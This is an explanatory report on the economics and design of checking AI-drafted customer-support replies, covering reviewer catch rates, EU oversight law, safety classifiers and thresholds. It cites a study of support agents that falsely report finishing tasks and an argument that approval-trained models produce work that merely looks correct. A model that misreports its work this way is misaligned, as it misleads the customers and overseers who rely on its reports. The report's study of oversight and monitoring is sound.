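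The median US customer service representative earns $21.53 an hour. At the shop's rate of $30, which covers some benefits and office costs, a ten-minute contact with a person costs $5. Automation with review is cheaper if the conversation needs only one reply, because the automation costs $0.99 and the review costs $1. But conversations often need several replies, and each one has to be reviewed. With four replies, the total is $4.99, about the same as having a person answer the customer directly.

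A vendor's "resolution" doesn't have to be a correct answer. Zendesk, another large vendor, bills for each automated resolution, which it defines as a request resolved without escalation to a human. If the software wrongly tells a customer that it is too late to return their boots, and the customer gives up, this could well count as a resolution because nobody escalated the request. The shop would then pay for the mistake. Lorikeet doesn't charge for unresolved tickets or handoffs to a person. That protects the business's budget, but the vendor earns nothing when its software correctly hands a request to a person.

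Published resolution rates vary widely, probably in part because definitions of "resolved" differ. Fin's reported average is 76% of conversations, while a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner found that only 14% of issues were fully resolved in self-service. The two figures aren't really comparable, because Gartner's is older and covers help pages as well as chatbots. Still, a deployer should want to know whether the customer or the vendor decided that the problem was solved.

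The shop can add the expected cost of errors to the $0.99 price of an automated conversation. If 2% of these conversations end in a wrong answer that costs $20, the average cost rises to $1.39. Unreviewed automation would remain cheaper than a $5 human contact until about 20% of conversations went wrong, even if the human never made a mistake. The $20 should include some lost future savings, because customers who have a bad experience may insist on a $5 human contact next time. Only 27% of customers in a 2026 Gartner survey said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

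Review is still worth its cost for support replies that make a decision rather than look something up, such as whether to uphold a dispute, pay an insurance claim or make an exception for someone in financial hardship. Errors here can easily cost more than the $73 at which review breaks even, and customers already expect to wait a day or more for a decision. It can also make sense to review everything for the first few weeks after a launch, when the error rate is still unknown and may be above 7.9%.

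### Where EU law requires a person

EU law doesn't generally require anyone to read ordinary emails, summaries or support replies before they go out. The closest rules are the human-oversight duty in the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR.

The AI Act's oversight duty covers only "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*), and deployers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (European Commission, *Article 26*). The duty wasn't yet in force in December 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the rules for the main group of high-risk uses were due to apply, according to the law firm Cooley. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices,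 start on 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit among the high-risk uses. A system that summarises CVs and ranks the applicants is probably high-risk, and so is a bank's support agent if it decides on loans. The shop's returns desk and an email about a parcel are not. The Commission expects most AI systems to pose little or no risk, while the law firm Gowling WLG expects most businesses to have some high-risk exposure, particularly in personnel, finance and decisions about customers. Both can be right, since one company may run dozens of systems.

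Even high-risk systems can be overseen without someone reading every output. Article 14 requires a check of each output in one case, remote biometric identification. There, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Automatically refusing a loan is such a decision. An automatic rejection email to a job applicant may also come under the rule if software made the decision to reject them. Telling a customer the returns policy doesn't, and refusing a $40 refund probably doesn't either.

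Summaries are harder to classify as automated decisions, because a person usually decides after reading one. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could perhaps extend to a summary that a caseworker follows without looking at the file, though a score that ranks people is a much clearer case.

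Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must still let people contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Reviewing decisions only for people who ask costs far less than reviewing everything. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22. Its full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it amended the AI Act and the regulations on aviation and machinery. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill that would loosen the contract exception.

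The AI Act's transparency rules took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, and companies must now disclose when people are dealing with an AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A company can meet this duty by adding one line of text to its chatbot, without a reviewer. A related rule, in force since the same date, covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026, *AI Transparency in European News Media*). The publisher must label such text unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newsroom that has an editor check each summary can publish without the label.

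## How many errors human reviewers catch

The support desk's figures so far assume that reviewers catch 70% of errors, which is probably too high. In three recent experiments, researchers planted errors in AI output, and people caught 33%, 39% and 44% of them.

### Experiments with planted errors

In the experiment closest to a support desk, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. The average doctor missed two-thirds of them, and only one doctor fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

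The errors weren't all subtle. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a reply that overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the last error. For each error, at least 65% of the doctors missed it but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited the draft and left the mistake in. Their edits were therefore not proof that they had read the draft carefully.

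This was a simulation, and doctors may take more care when a real patient will read the reply. But 22% of the drafts were wrong, far more than in most deployed systems, and people generally find common errors more easily than rare ones.

Programmers did only slightly better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a deployer would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

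In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored teaching videos and then judged an AI's scores for the same videos. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores, even though they had already scored the videos themselves and the instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong. Scoring a lesson is partly subjective, so some of the misses may have been differences of opinion.

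These studies are small and cover quite different tasks, and none of them measured customer support. Based on their results, a pessimistic deployer could reasonably try 30%.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

A reviewer can also make a good output worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked alone, and the others each used one of 13 language models. Experienced peers graded the work out of 7.

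On analysis and writing tasks, people working alone scored 3.52 on average. Weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people who used them scored about 4.3. The strongest models scored 5.0 to 6.0 alone, but people who used them also scored about 4.3, even though a grade of 5 doubled their pay from $15 to $30.

Merali concludes that people improved the weak models' work but made the strong models' work worse. But the participants were doing the tasks with a chatbot's help, not checking finished answers, so some of the loss may have come from how they used it. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a draft has fewer ways to make it worse.

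Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one of the experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the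 AI.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly predate current language models. In most of them, people chose from a fixed set of answers. Models have since improved a great deal, which probably makes the unfavourable case more common. For example, if a support desk hires temporary reviewers who know the returns policy less well than the model does, the reviewers may add errors.

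### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to accept what an automated system recommends even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

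Training in AI doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free answers.

Reviewers may check more carefully after an obvious failure, but perhaps not for long. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Eleven cases are too few to show how quickly vigilance fades.

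People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when there is no AI for them to trust. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. As cancerous cells became rarer, students mistook a larger share of them for healthy ones. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of them. On the example desk only 2% of replies are wrong, so a reviewer would see 49 sound replies for each bad one.

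Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cells than a single student did. If reviewers err independently and each catches a share p of errors, at least two out of three will catch an error with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If each catches 30%, a majority of three catches only 22%. If the desk instead holds a reply whenever any of the three objects, it catches 66%, but three people must read each reply and there are more false alarms. Real reviewers also tend to overlook the same things, so the gain would be smaller.

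Reviewers who are short of time can miss nearly every error. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which a company asks the court for a judgment because the defendant hasn't responded. Court staff have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files average 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

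Law students who had up to ten minutes per case and no AI help rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They also had recent training and a checklist, so the extra time doesn't explain the whole difference. Programmers likewise spent longer on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), but they spent some of the extra time on the repair.

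Some reviewers could not find the error however long they looked. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Even skilled reviewers need access to the source. If they can't open the customer's order, they can't tell that a reply gives the wrong purchase date, and they will catch almost no errors of that kind. People also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

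AI errors may be harder to recognise than human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that models make mistakes unlike those reviewers are used to seeing from colleagues, and that training on human approval favours work that looks correct. The argument is about AI-generated research, and it would apply more to a fluent explanation of a policy that doesn't exist than to a wrong return date.

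### The support desk with a 30% catch rate

If the desk's reviewers catch 30% of errors and everything else stays the same, the illustrative figures change as follows.

| | 70% catch rate | 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught a month | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| Escaped errors a month | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Total monthly cost | $1,148,000 | $1,292,000 |
| Saved per dollar of review | 25 cents | 11 cents |
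| Break-even error rate | 7.9% | 18.5% |
| Error cost above which review pays, if 2% are wrong | $73 | $169 |

A replacement has to stop 6,000 errors a month to match the reviewers, rather than the 14,000 implied by the assumed 70% catch rate. A deployer that compares new software with that assumed rate, or with a perfect reader, could reject software that catches more errors than its current reviewers do.

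The desk could ask reviewers to slow down. Under the exponential detection curve used earlier, a reviewer who finds 30% of errors in two minutes needs about 6.8 minutes to find 70%. Each review would then cost about $3.40 but save only 25 cents.

Reviewing only the replies about product safety still pays easily, since $10,000 of reading a month would prevent an expected $300,000 in losses.

Weak review also makes the model look better than it is, because counting only the mistakes that reviewers correct would give an error rate of 0.6% instead of 2%. Managers may then conclude that the model hardly needs checking and give reviewers even less time.

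### Testing a review step

In the most direct test, which the researchers used, a supervisor slips known errors into the queue, counts how many the reviewers stop, and makes sure the rest never reach a customer. If reviewers catch 30 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 22% and 40%. The consultancy BCG also recommends telling reviewers when they have missed a planted error, to keep them alert. It warns that too many tests would use up the time the AI saves.

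Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, as Lijo notes. People tend to plant noticeable errors, while the model's own errors may cluster in questions that reviewers also find hard. Suppose half the desk's questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets 1% of the easy questions wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of those errors. It gets 3% of the hard questions wrong, and reviewers miss 80% of those errors. Reviewers would miss 50% of errors planted evenly across both groups, but 65% of the model's own errors, because three-quarters of those are in hard questions.

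In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the model's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model and the reviewers fail independently. In this example the ratio is 1.3. To calculate it, the desk needs an expert to reread some approved replies and find the errors the reviewers missed.

A test that takes less work compares how often reviewers reject outputs with how often the outputs are wrong. BCG gives the example of a system expected to be wrong 20% of the time whose reviewers flag only 5% of its output. Even if every flag is justified, they catch only a quarter of the errors. When the two rates match, reviewers may still be missing most errors, because some of the outputs they reject may be sound. On the example desk, reviewers who caught 30% of errors and wrongly rejected 1.4% of sound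 replies would reject about 2% of all replies, which matches the model's error rate, but most errors would still go out.

Review times can expose approvals made too quickly for a proper check. Law students working as research assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes to check a Los Angeles debt case properly. The court took four minutes for 55 pages, or less than five seconds a page. A support desk could time a few careful reviewers with the policy open beside them, then look for approvals that took a small fraction of that time. A long review is weak evidence of careful checking, since the reviewer may have taken a break. Mouse and keyboard activity is also weak evidence. In the programming study, people who fixed a hidden defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking.

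### Repairing weak review

One reply is that the experiments tested badly designed review, and that deployers should fix the design before giving up on reviewers. BCG argues that many companies rely on human oversight without designing it. These companies give reviewers outputs with no supporting evidence, set efficiency targets that penalize careful reading, and make errors tedious to report.

In the Los Angeles study, Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the passage it relied on in the original file. In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those working alone. They rejected 94% of cases with an inflated claim, compared with 61% for students working alone, though there were only 18 such cases. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes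 but accepted some.

This seems compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that showing people an AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference. An explanation gives the reviewer a reason to believe the answer, while a highlighted passage lets them check it quickly. A support desk could show the relevant line of the returns policy and the order date next to each draft.

Practice with known answers can also help. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants got feedback on practice images, of which 20% showed cancerous cells for some participants and 50% for others. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

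That trade could easily lose money at the example desk. Each extra percentage point of false alarms causes 9,800 needless rewrites a month, which cost $19,600, while each extra point on the catch rate saves only $3,600. The catch rate would have to rise by more than five points for every extra point of false alarms to break even.

In the programming study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Some of that improvement may come from practice with the task, but together with the court study, it suggests that better review design can make a real difference and that people aren't limited to catching 30% of errors. Full review at the example desk would lose money even if reviewers caught every error, but better design is worth paying for on the replies that a person should still read.

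### What a poor reviewer still supplies

Reviewers who miss most individual errors can still be good at noticing a new kind of fault, because it recurs across many replies. Suppose someone edits the shop's instructions and the model starts wrongly telling customers that sale items can't be returned. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting the mistake, the chance that at least one of the first ten readings will catch it is 97%. This helps only if reviewers can report a pattern instead of just fixing the reply in front of them, and if they don't all misunderstand the policy in the same way.

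People can also object to something nobody told them to check. For example, a reply may follow the returns policy exactly and still be wrong because the policy is unfair or out of date. Ghanem argues that even independent automated checks can't decide what the rules should require, and leaves that decision to people, along with accountability and the authority to halt a system.

Human review also gives the deployer someone to hold responsible for a reply. But the shop might do better to make a manager responsible for the returns instructions, with the power to change them or switch off the model, than to hold 200 reviewers responsible for replies they barely had time to read.

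## Blocking bad outputs with classifiers

If reviewers catch 30% of errors, the example desk pays $1 million a month to stop 6,000 of them. Software can check the same replies for a few thousand dollars before they go out, and its accuracy doesn't drop towards the end of a shift. The errors it can find depend mostly on what information it has besides the draft.

### From draft to customer

Suppose the model drafts an answer about the boots that also offers a $40 refund. Fixed rules, written in ordinary code, usually run first because they cost almost nothing. They compare the recipient's address with the one on the order, check that the refund is no more than the customer paid, and search the text for anything that looks like a card number. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes similar rules for simulated airline and retail support, which stop an action if, for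 example, the customer isn't eligible, the customer hasn't consented, or the refund details are wrong.

A trained safety classifier screens text for problems that are hard to capture in written rules, such as abuse or dangerous advice. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples, and it then scores each new text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer kind that takes a written policy as input and reasons about whether the text breaks it. The deployer can change the policy without retraining the model, though OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate.

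A support check compares the draft with a source. In OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails*, a model gets the policy article, the conversation and the drafted reply, and returns true or false. More elaborate versions split the reply into claims and estimate the chance that the source supports each one. If the draft allows the customer 60 days to return the boots and the policy allows 30, that claim should get a low score.

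| Error in the reply | What the check needs besides the reply | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| An insult | Nothing | Trained classifier |
| A card number | Nothing | Fixed rule |
| Another customer's address | The customer's record | Fixed rule |
| A refund larger than the price paid | The order | Fixed rule |
| A wrong return window | The returns policy | Support check |
| A correct quotation from an outdated policy | Knowledge that the policy has changed | None of these |

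The same classifier can detect insults for thousands of companies because an insult is recognisable from the text alone. Recognising a wrong return window takes more than the text, because "60 days" can be right at one shop and wrong at another. If the fact isn't in any document the shop holds, the software has to search for it, which costs much more. *VEX-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of checking an article against the web at over 20 cents, while the cheap models that wrote the articles charged about 0.1 cents for each.

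Fixed rules miss any part of a policy that hasn't been turned into a rule. *NOMOS* (2026) presents software that converts written policies into rules automatically. In a retail test, it seemed to cut policy violations to 3.3%. The researchers then scored two more clauses as well, on where refunds go and on exchanging an item for an identical one. The measured violation rate rose to 6.9%, because the software had written no rule for either clause. Without any rules, it was 30.8%.

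A support check can also pass a reply that is accurate but shouldn't be sent. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) gives the example of a customer who joined through a friend's invitation. The records show the friend's bonus, so a reply that mentions the amount passes the check, but it breaks the company's disclosure rules. The researchers therefore scored replies against a rulebook as well as against the records.

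### True and false flags at the support desk

Suppose the desk's classifier catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. The table shows its flags over a month, first for the desk's ordinary errors and then for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 replies. The figures are illustrative.

| | Ordinary errors (2%) | Rare harm (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 20,000 | 100 |
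| Bad replies caught | 16,000 | 80 |
| Bad replies missed | 4,000 | 20 |
| Other replies flagged | 29,400 | 29,997 |
| Share of flags that are real | 35% | About 1 in 375 |

The classifier catches more ordinary errors than human reviewers would even at a 70% catch rate. It is no less accurate on the rare harm, but most of its flags for that harm are false alarms, because the harm is 200 times rarer and there are just as many harmless replies to flag by mistake. For half of those flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 12,500 harmless replies.

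Flags can be worth checking even when nearly all of them are false. If the rare harm is a data leak that costs $5,000, the average flag represents about $13 of expected loss, which easily justifies spending a dollar of someone's time to check it. This only works if that person still recognises the real leak after hundreds of false alarms.

A check's flags can also be right less often in live use than in a test if errors are rarer in live use. In the simulated retail support of *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), 60% of outcomes were wrong. A final check rejected 61% of the wrong outcomes and 17% of the correct ones, so 84% of its rejections were right. At the desk, where 2% are wrong, only about 7% of the same check's rejections would be right. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests software that verifies citations, concludes that model-based checks are worthwhile mainly where errors are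 common or where people filter the flags afterwards.

### How accurate the checks are

Safety classifiers can have false-alarm rates far below 3%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial that recorded its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate was no higher than about 0.05%. If the desk's check for the rare harm had that false-alarm rate and still caught 80% of cases, it would raise 500 false flags a month instead of 30,000, and about one flag in seven would be real.

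False alarms are much more common on harmless text that resembles the content the classifier is meant to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the system's first version, reports false alarms on 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions and 26% of expert ones. Larger classifiers generally did better.

Support checks are far less accurate. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a system that combines three models on 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. On average across 11 datasets, the system caught 77% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of the supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but its overall score was about level with the best published checkers in November 2026. At those rates, the desk would get more than 175,000 false flags a month, and only 8% of all its flags would be correct.

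Replies about a short returns policy are probably easier to check than these claims, many of which concern long articles or expert answers. Two of the three models confidently agreed that a fifth of the claims were supported, and 98.7% of those were. Simple rules didn't always help. One that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones.

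These rates are per claim, and a reply may contain several claims. If replies contain five claims each and the check wrongly flags 3% of sound claims, it will flag about 14% of sound replies, assuming its mistakes are independent. To keep false alarms to 3% of sound replies, the desk needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% per claim.

Detectors also raise false alarms over ordinary conversation. In *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of a legal chatbot, two off-the-shelf detectors caught 97% and 98% of errors, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were correct. They treated suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks as unsupported claims. With a detector designed to filter these out, about 54% of flags were correct. In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, a study of customer service conversations from four large brands, Zimmerman,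 Tredup and colleagues also list small talk among the things that existing checks don't handle.

Tests with planted errors can overstate how well software catches real ones, as they can for human reviewers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most errors and most of its flags are right. One detector scored 0.996 on errors a model was told to make, but only about 0.67 on errors models made without being told to. All the detectors did worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. The detectors used models that are now old, and newer ones probably do better. Long sources are hard for people too, and the study's trained annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time.

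### After a block

The cheapest way to handle a blocked reply is to have the model try again, which works best if the model is told why the reply was blocked. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested retries in simulated airline support. Whenever the support model tried to change a booking, a second model checked the change against the policy and the conversation. The second model then approved the change or sent it back with a short explanation, for example that the customer hadn't confirmed yet. The share of tasks completed correctly in all four trials rose by 12 percentage points for two of the support models tested and by 6 for the third.

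Fixed rules that used only the details of the booking change did worse. They raised the share by 6 points for one model but lowered it by 4 and 14 points for the others, because they blocked too many legitimate changes. Access to the conversation seems to explain the difference. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of the second model, none of the tasks that called for a change succeeded in 104 trials.

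Retrying until a draft passes gives the model more chances to produce a wrong answer that the classifier misses. Suppose the desk's model gets half of its retries wrong on the 16,000 replies that the classifier rightly blocked, and the classifier still misses 20% of errors. If the desk keeps retrying until a draft passes, about 2,700 of those 16,000 customers will get a wrong answer, raising escaped errors from 4,000 to about 6,700. Retrying may not help if the mistake comes from the shop's instructions. Limiting the desk to one or two retries is safer.

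Software can also edit the reply. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the source, and rewriting them. One claim was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source gave only the possible prison term. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the prison term. Across 916 flagged answers, deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%, but three AI judges found unsupported content more often after rewriting.

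Human annotators judged 176 of these answers sound, but the software edited 83.5% of those too. The study didn't measure whether the edited answers were still useful, so a shop should be wary of letting software delete sentences from its replies.

A refusal is safer for the shop but unhelpful to the customer. In a support example from NVIDIA, the system either gives the customer a stock apology that it can't help or passes the conversation to a human agent. Suppose the desk refuses every flagged reply and each refusal leads to a $5 contact with a person. The 29,400 false alarms cost $147,000 a month, and the 16,000 correct refusals save $15 each, or $240,000, for a net saving of $93,000. Having a person read each flagged draft instead costs about $1 per draft, but the desk needs enough reviewers to keep up with the flags.

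### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the deployer chooses the score at which the software blocks a reply. The best threshold depends on what happens next. If a person reads each blocked reply, blocking saves money when the chance of an error is above 7.9%, the same break-even rate as for full review, or above 18.5% if reviewers catch only 30% of errors. If the desk refuses and the customer needs a $5 contact, blocking saves money only above 25%, because an escaped error costs $20. A retry costs about a cent, so it can be worthwhile even when the chance of an error is small.

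A score often isn't a true probability. The checker used by Mulakkayala and colleagues gave 2,050 claims less than a 10% chance of having support, but human annotators had marked only 46% of those as unsupported. The desk therefore needs a sample of replies an expert has already judged, so it can count the right and wrong flags at each possible threshold. The table gives these counts for 6,921 claims from the study, 1,206 of which were unsupported.

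| Flag claims with a support score below | Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Share of newly added flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 | 46% |
| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 16% |
| 0.70 | 1,059 | 1,800 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 9% |

At a threshold of 0.90, a third of all flags are right, which looks good enough for any of the desk's options. But the flags added after 0.10 are right much less often. With the desk's costs, the extra flags would be worth reading if reviewers caught 70% of errors, though only just at the higher thresholds. If reviewers caught 30%, or if the desk refused every flagged reply, it should stop at 0.10. (The claims came from answers that another detector had already flagged, so more of them were wrong than at the desk.)

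Developers of safety classifiers make the same trade-off with weights instead of dollars. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) screen requests to Google's Gemini models to catch those seeking help with cyberattacks. To choose a threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. Ordinary traffic gets the largest weight because attacks are rare. A deployer can also set the threshold by the rate of false alarms it will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

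A single threshold may not suit every subject. Mulakkayala and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.50 flagged 50% of claims in answers to questions but only 34% in summaries. A shop could set separate thresholds for returns, deliveries and product safety if it has enough judged replies for each.

### Running cost and delay

Classifiers are now cheap enough to run that cost is rarely the deciding factor in using one. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the newer one adds about 1%. If a reply costs one cent to write, the first version would add $2,370 a month for the desk's million replies, and the newer one would add about $100.

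Most of the saving comes from running a cheap check on every reply and a more expensive check only on the doubtful ones. The average cost per reply is the cost of the cheap check plus the cost of the expensive one multiplied by the share of replies sent to it. In an earlier version from Cunningham and colleagues, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. Together they cost about 43% as much as running the second check on everything (0.33 + 0.10), and the first check accounted for 77% of that total.

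The researchers then replaced the first check with a probe, a small calculation on the internal states that the model already produces as it writes. In the shadow run, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second check. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal states, so it needs the vendor to offer a probe.

Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. The system passes requests that score low, blocks those that score high, and sends the rest to a larger model. Together, the probe and the larger model made slightly fewer weighted errors than the larger model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The gap between the thresholds has to be set carefully. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a classifier for toxic text used a threshold of 0.15. With a margin of 0.05 on either side,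 it sent on only borderline cases, but with a margin of 0.15 it sent on most of the traffic.

The benefit is less clear for checking whether sources support a claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a cheap model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. The cheap model cost 5 cents per 1,000 claims and let through 23% of the unsupported ones. Astra cost $8.93 per 1,000 and let through 14%, but it also rejected more supported claims, so the two models were about equally accurate overall. Sending Astra only the claims on which the cheap model was unsure cost $2.92 per 1,000 and let through 19%. Sending it a similar number of claims at random gave about the same accuracy, so the cheap model's confidence was of little use in choosing which claims to send. The company that employs do Rosario and Atef sells claim checking.

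Even Astra would cost the desk about $9,000 a month at one claim per reply, less than 1% of the cost of full human review. Some checks use much more computing. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches.

Small checking models add little delay. *Protect* (2025) reports a median of 65 milliseconds to reach a verdict on text, with the explanation coming later. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, reports 76 to 162 milliseconds for a small model that checks whether an answer is supported by its source text, compared with 2 to 5 seconds and 1 to 3 cents per request for a large model. A customer in a chat would notice a five-second wait, but it hardly matters for email.

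A small detector built for one task can also be more accurate than a large general model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies support agents that wrongly report having finished a task. When each method could flag 5% of conversations, a small detector caught 51% of these false reports and a large model caught 6%. The small detector took 9 milliseconds and the large model took about 4,000. Neither was precise enough to act without human review.

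To avoid delays, OpenAI runs some of its slower checks while the user is already receiving the answer, and steps in if they find something unsafe. This works better for a long conversation than for a single email, which nobody can recall once it is sent.

Limits on response time can also cause blocks unrelated to errors. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter designed to answer within 100 milliseconds at least 90% of the time. To meet that target, it rejects any prompt above a maximum length without checking it, which affects 2.1% of traffic. If the same share of the desk's conversations were too long, it would block 21,000 replies a month without checking them, which is more than the number of wrong replies.

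## Choosing which outputs a person still checks

The classifier at the example desk flags 45,400 of the million monthly replies, and 16,000 of those flags are correct. At two minutes each, a person would need about 1,500 hours to read the flagged replies, compared with 33,000 hours to read all of them. Before relying on flags, the desk should decide which replies a person must read whether or not the classifier flags them.

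### Replies that always go to a person

A deployer can sort its outputs by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it. The desk might sort its outputs as follows.

| Reply | Likely harm if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | A second contact | Yes, with a correction | A person, if flagged |
| Returns policy | A lost refund or sale | Usually, if the customer complains | A person, if flagged |
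| Refund above $500 | The refund | Sometimes | Always a person |
| Deleting an account | Lost records | No | Always a person |
| Product safety | Injury | No | Always a person |

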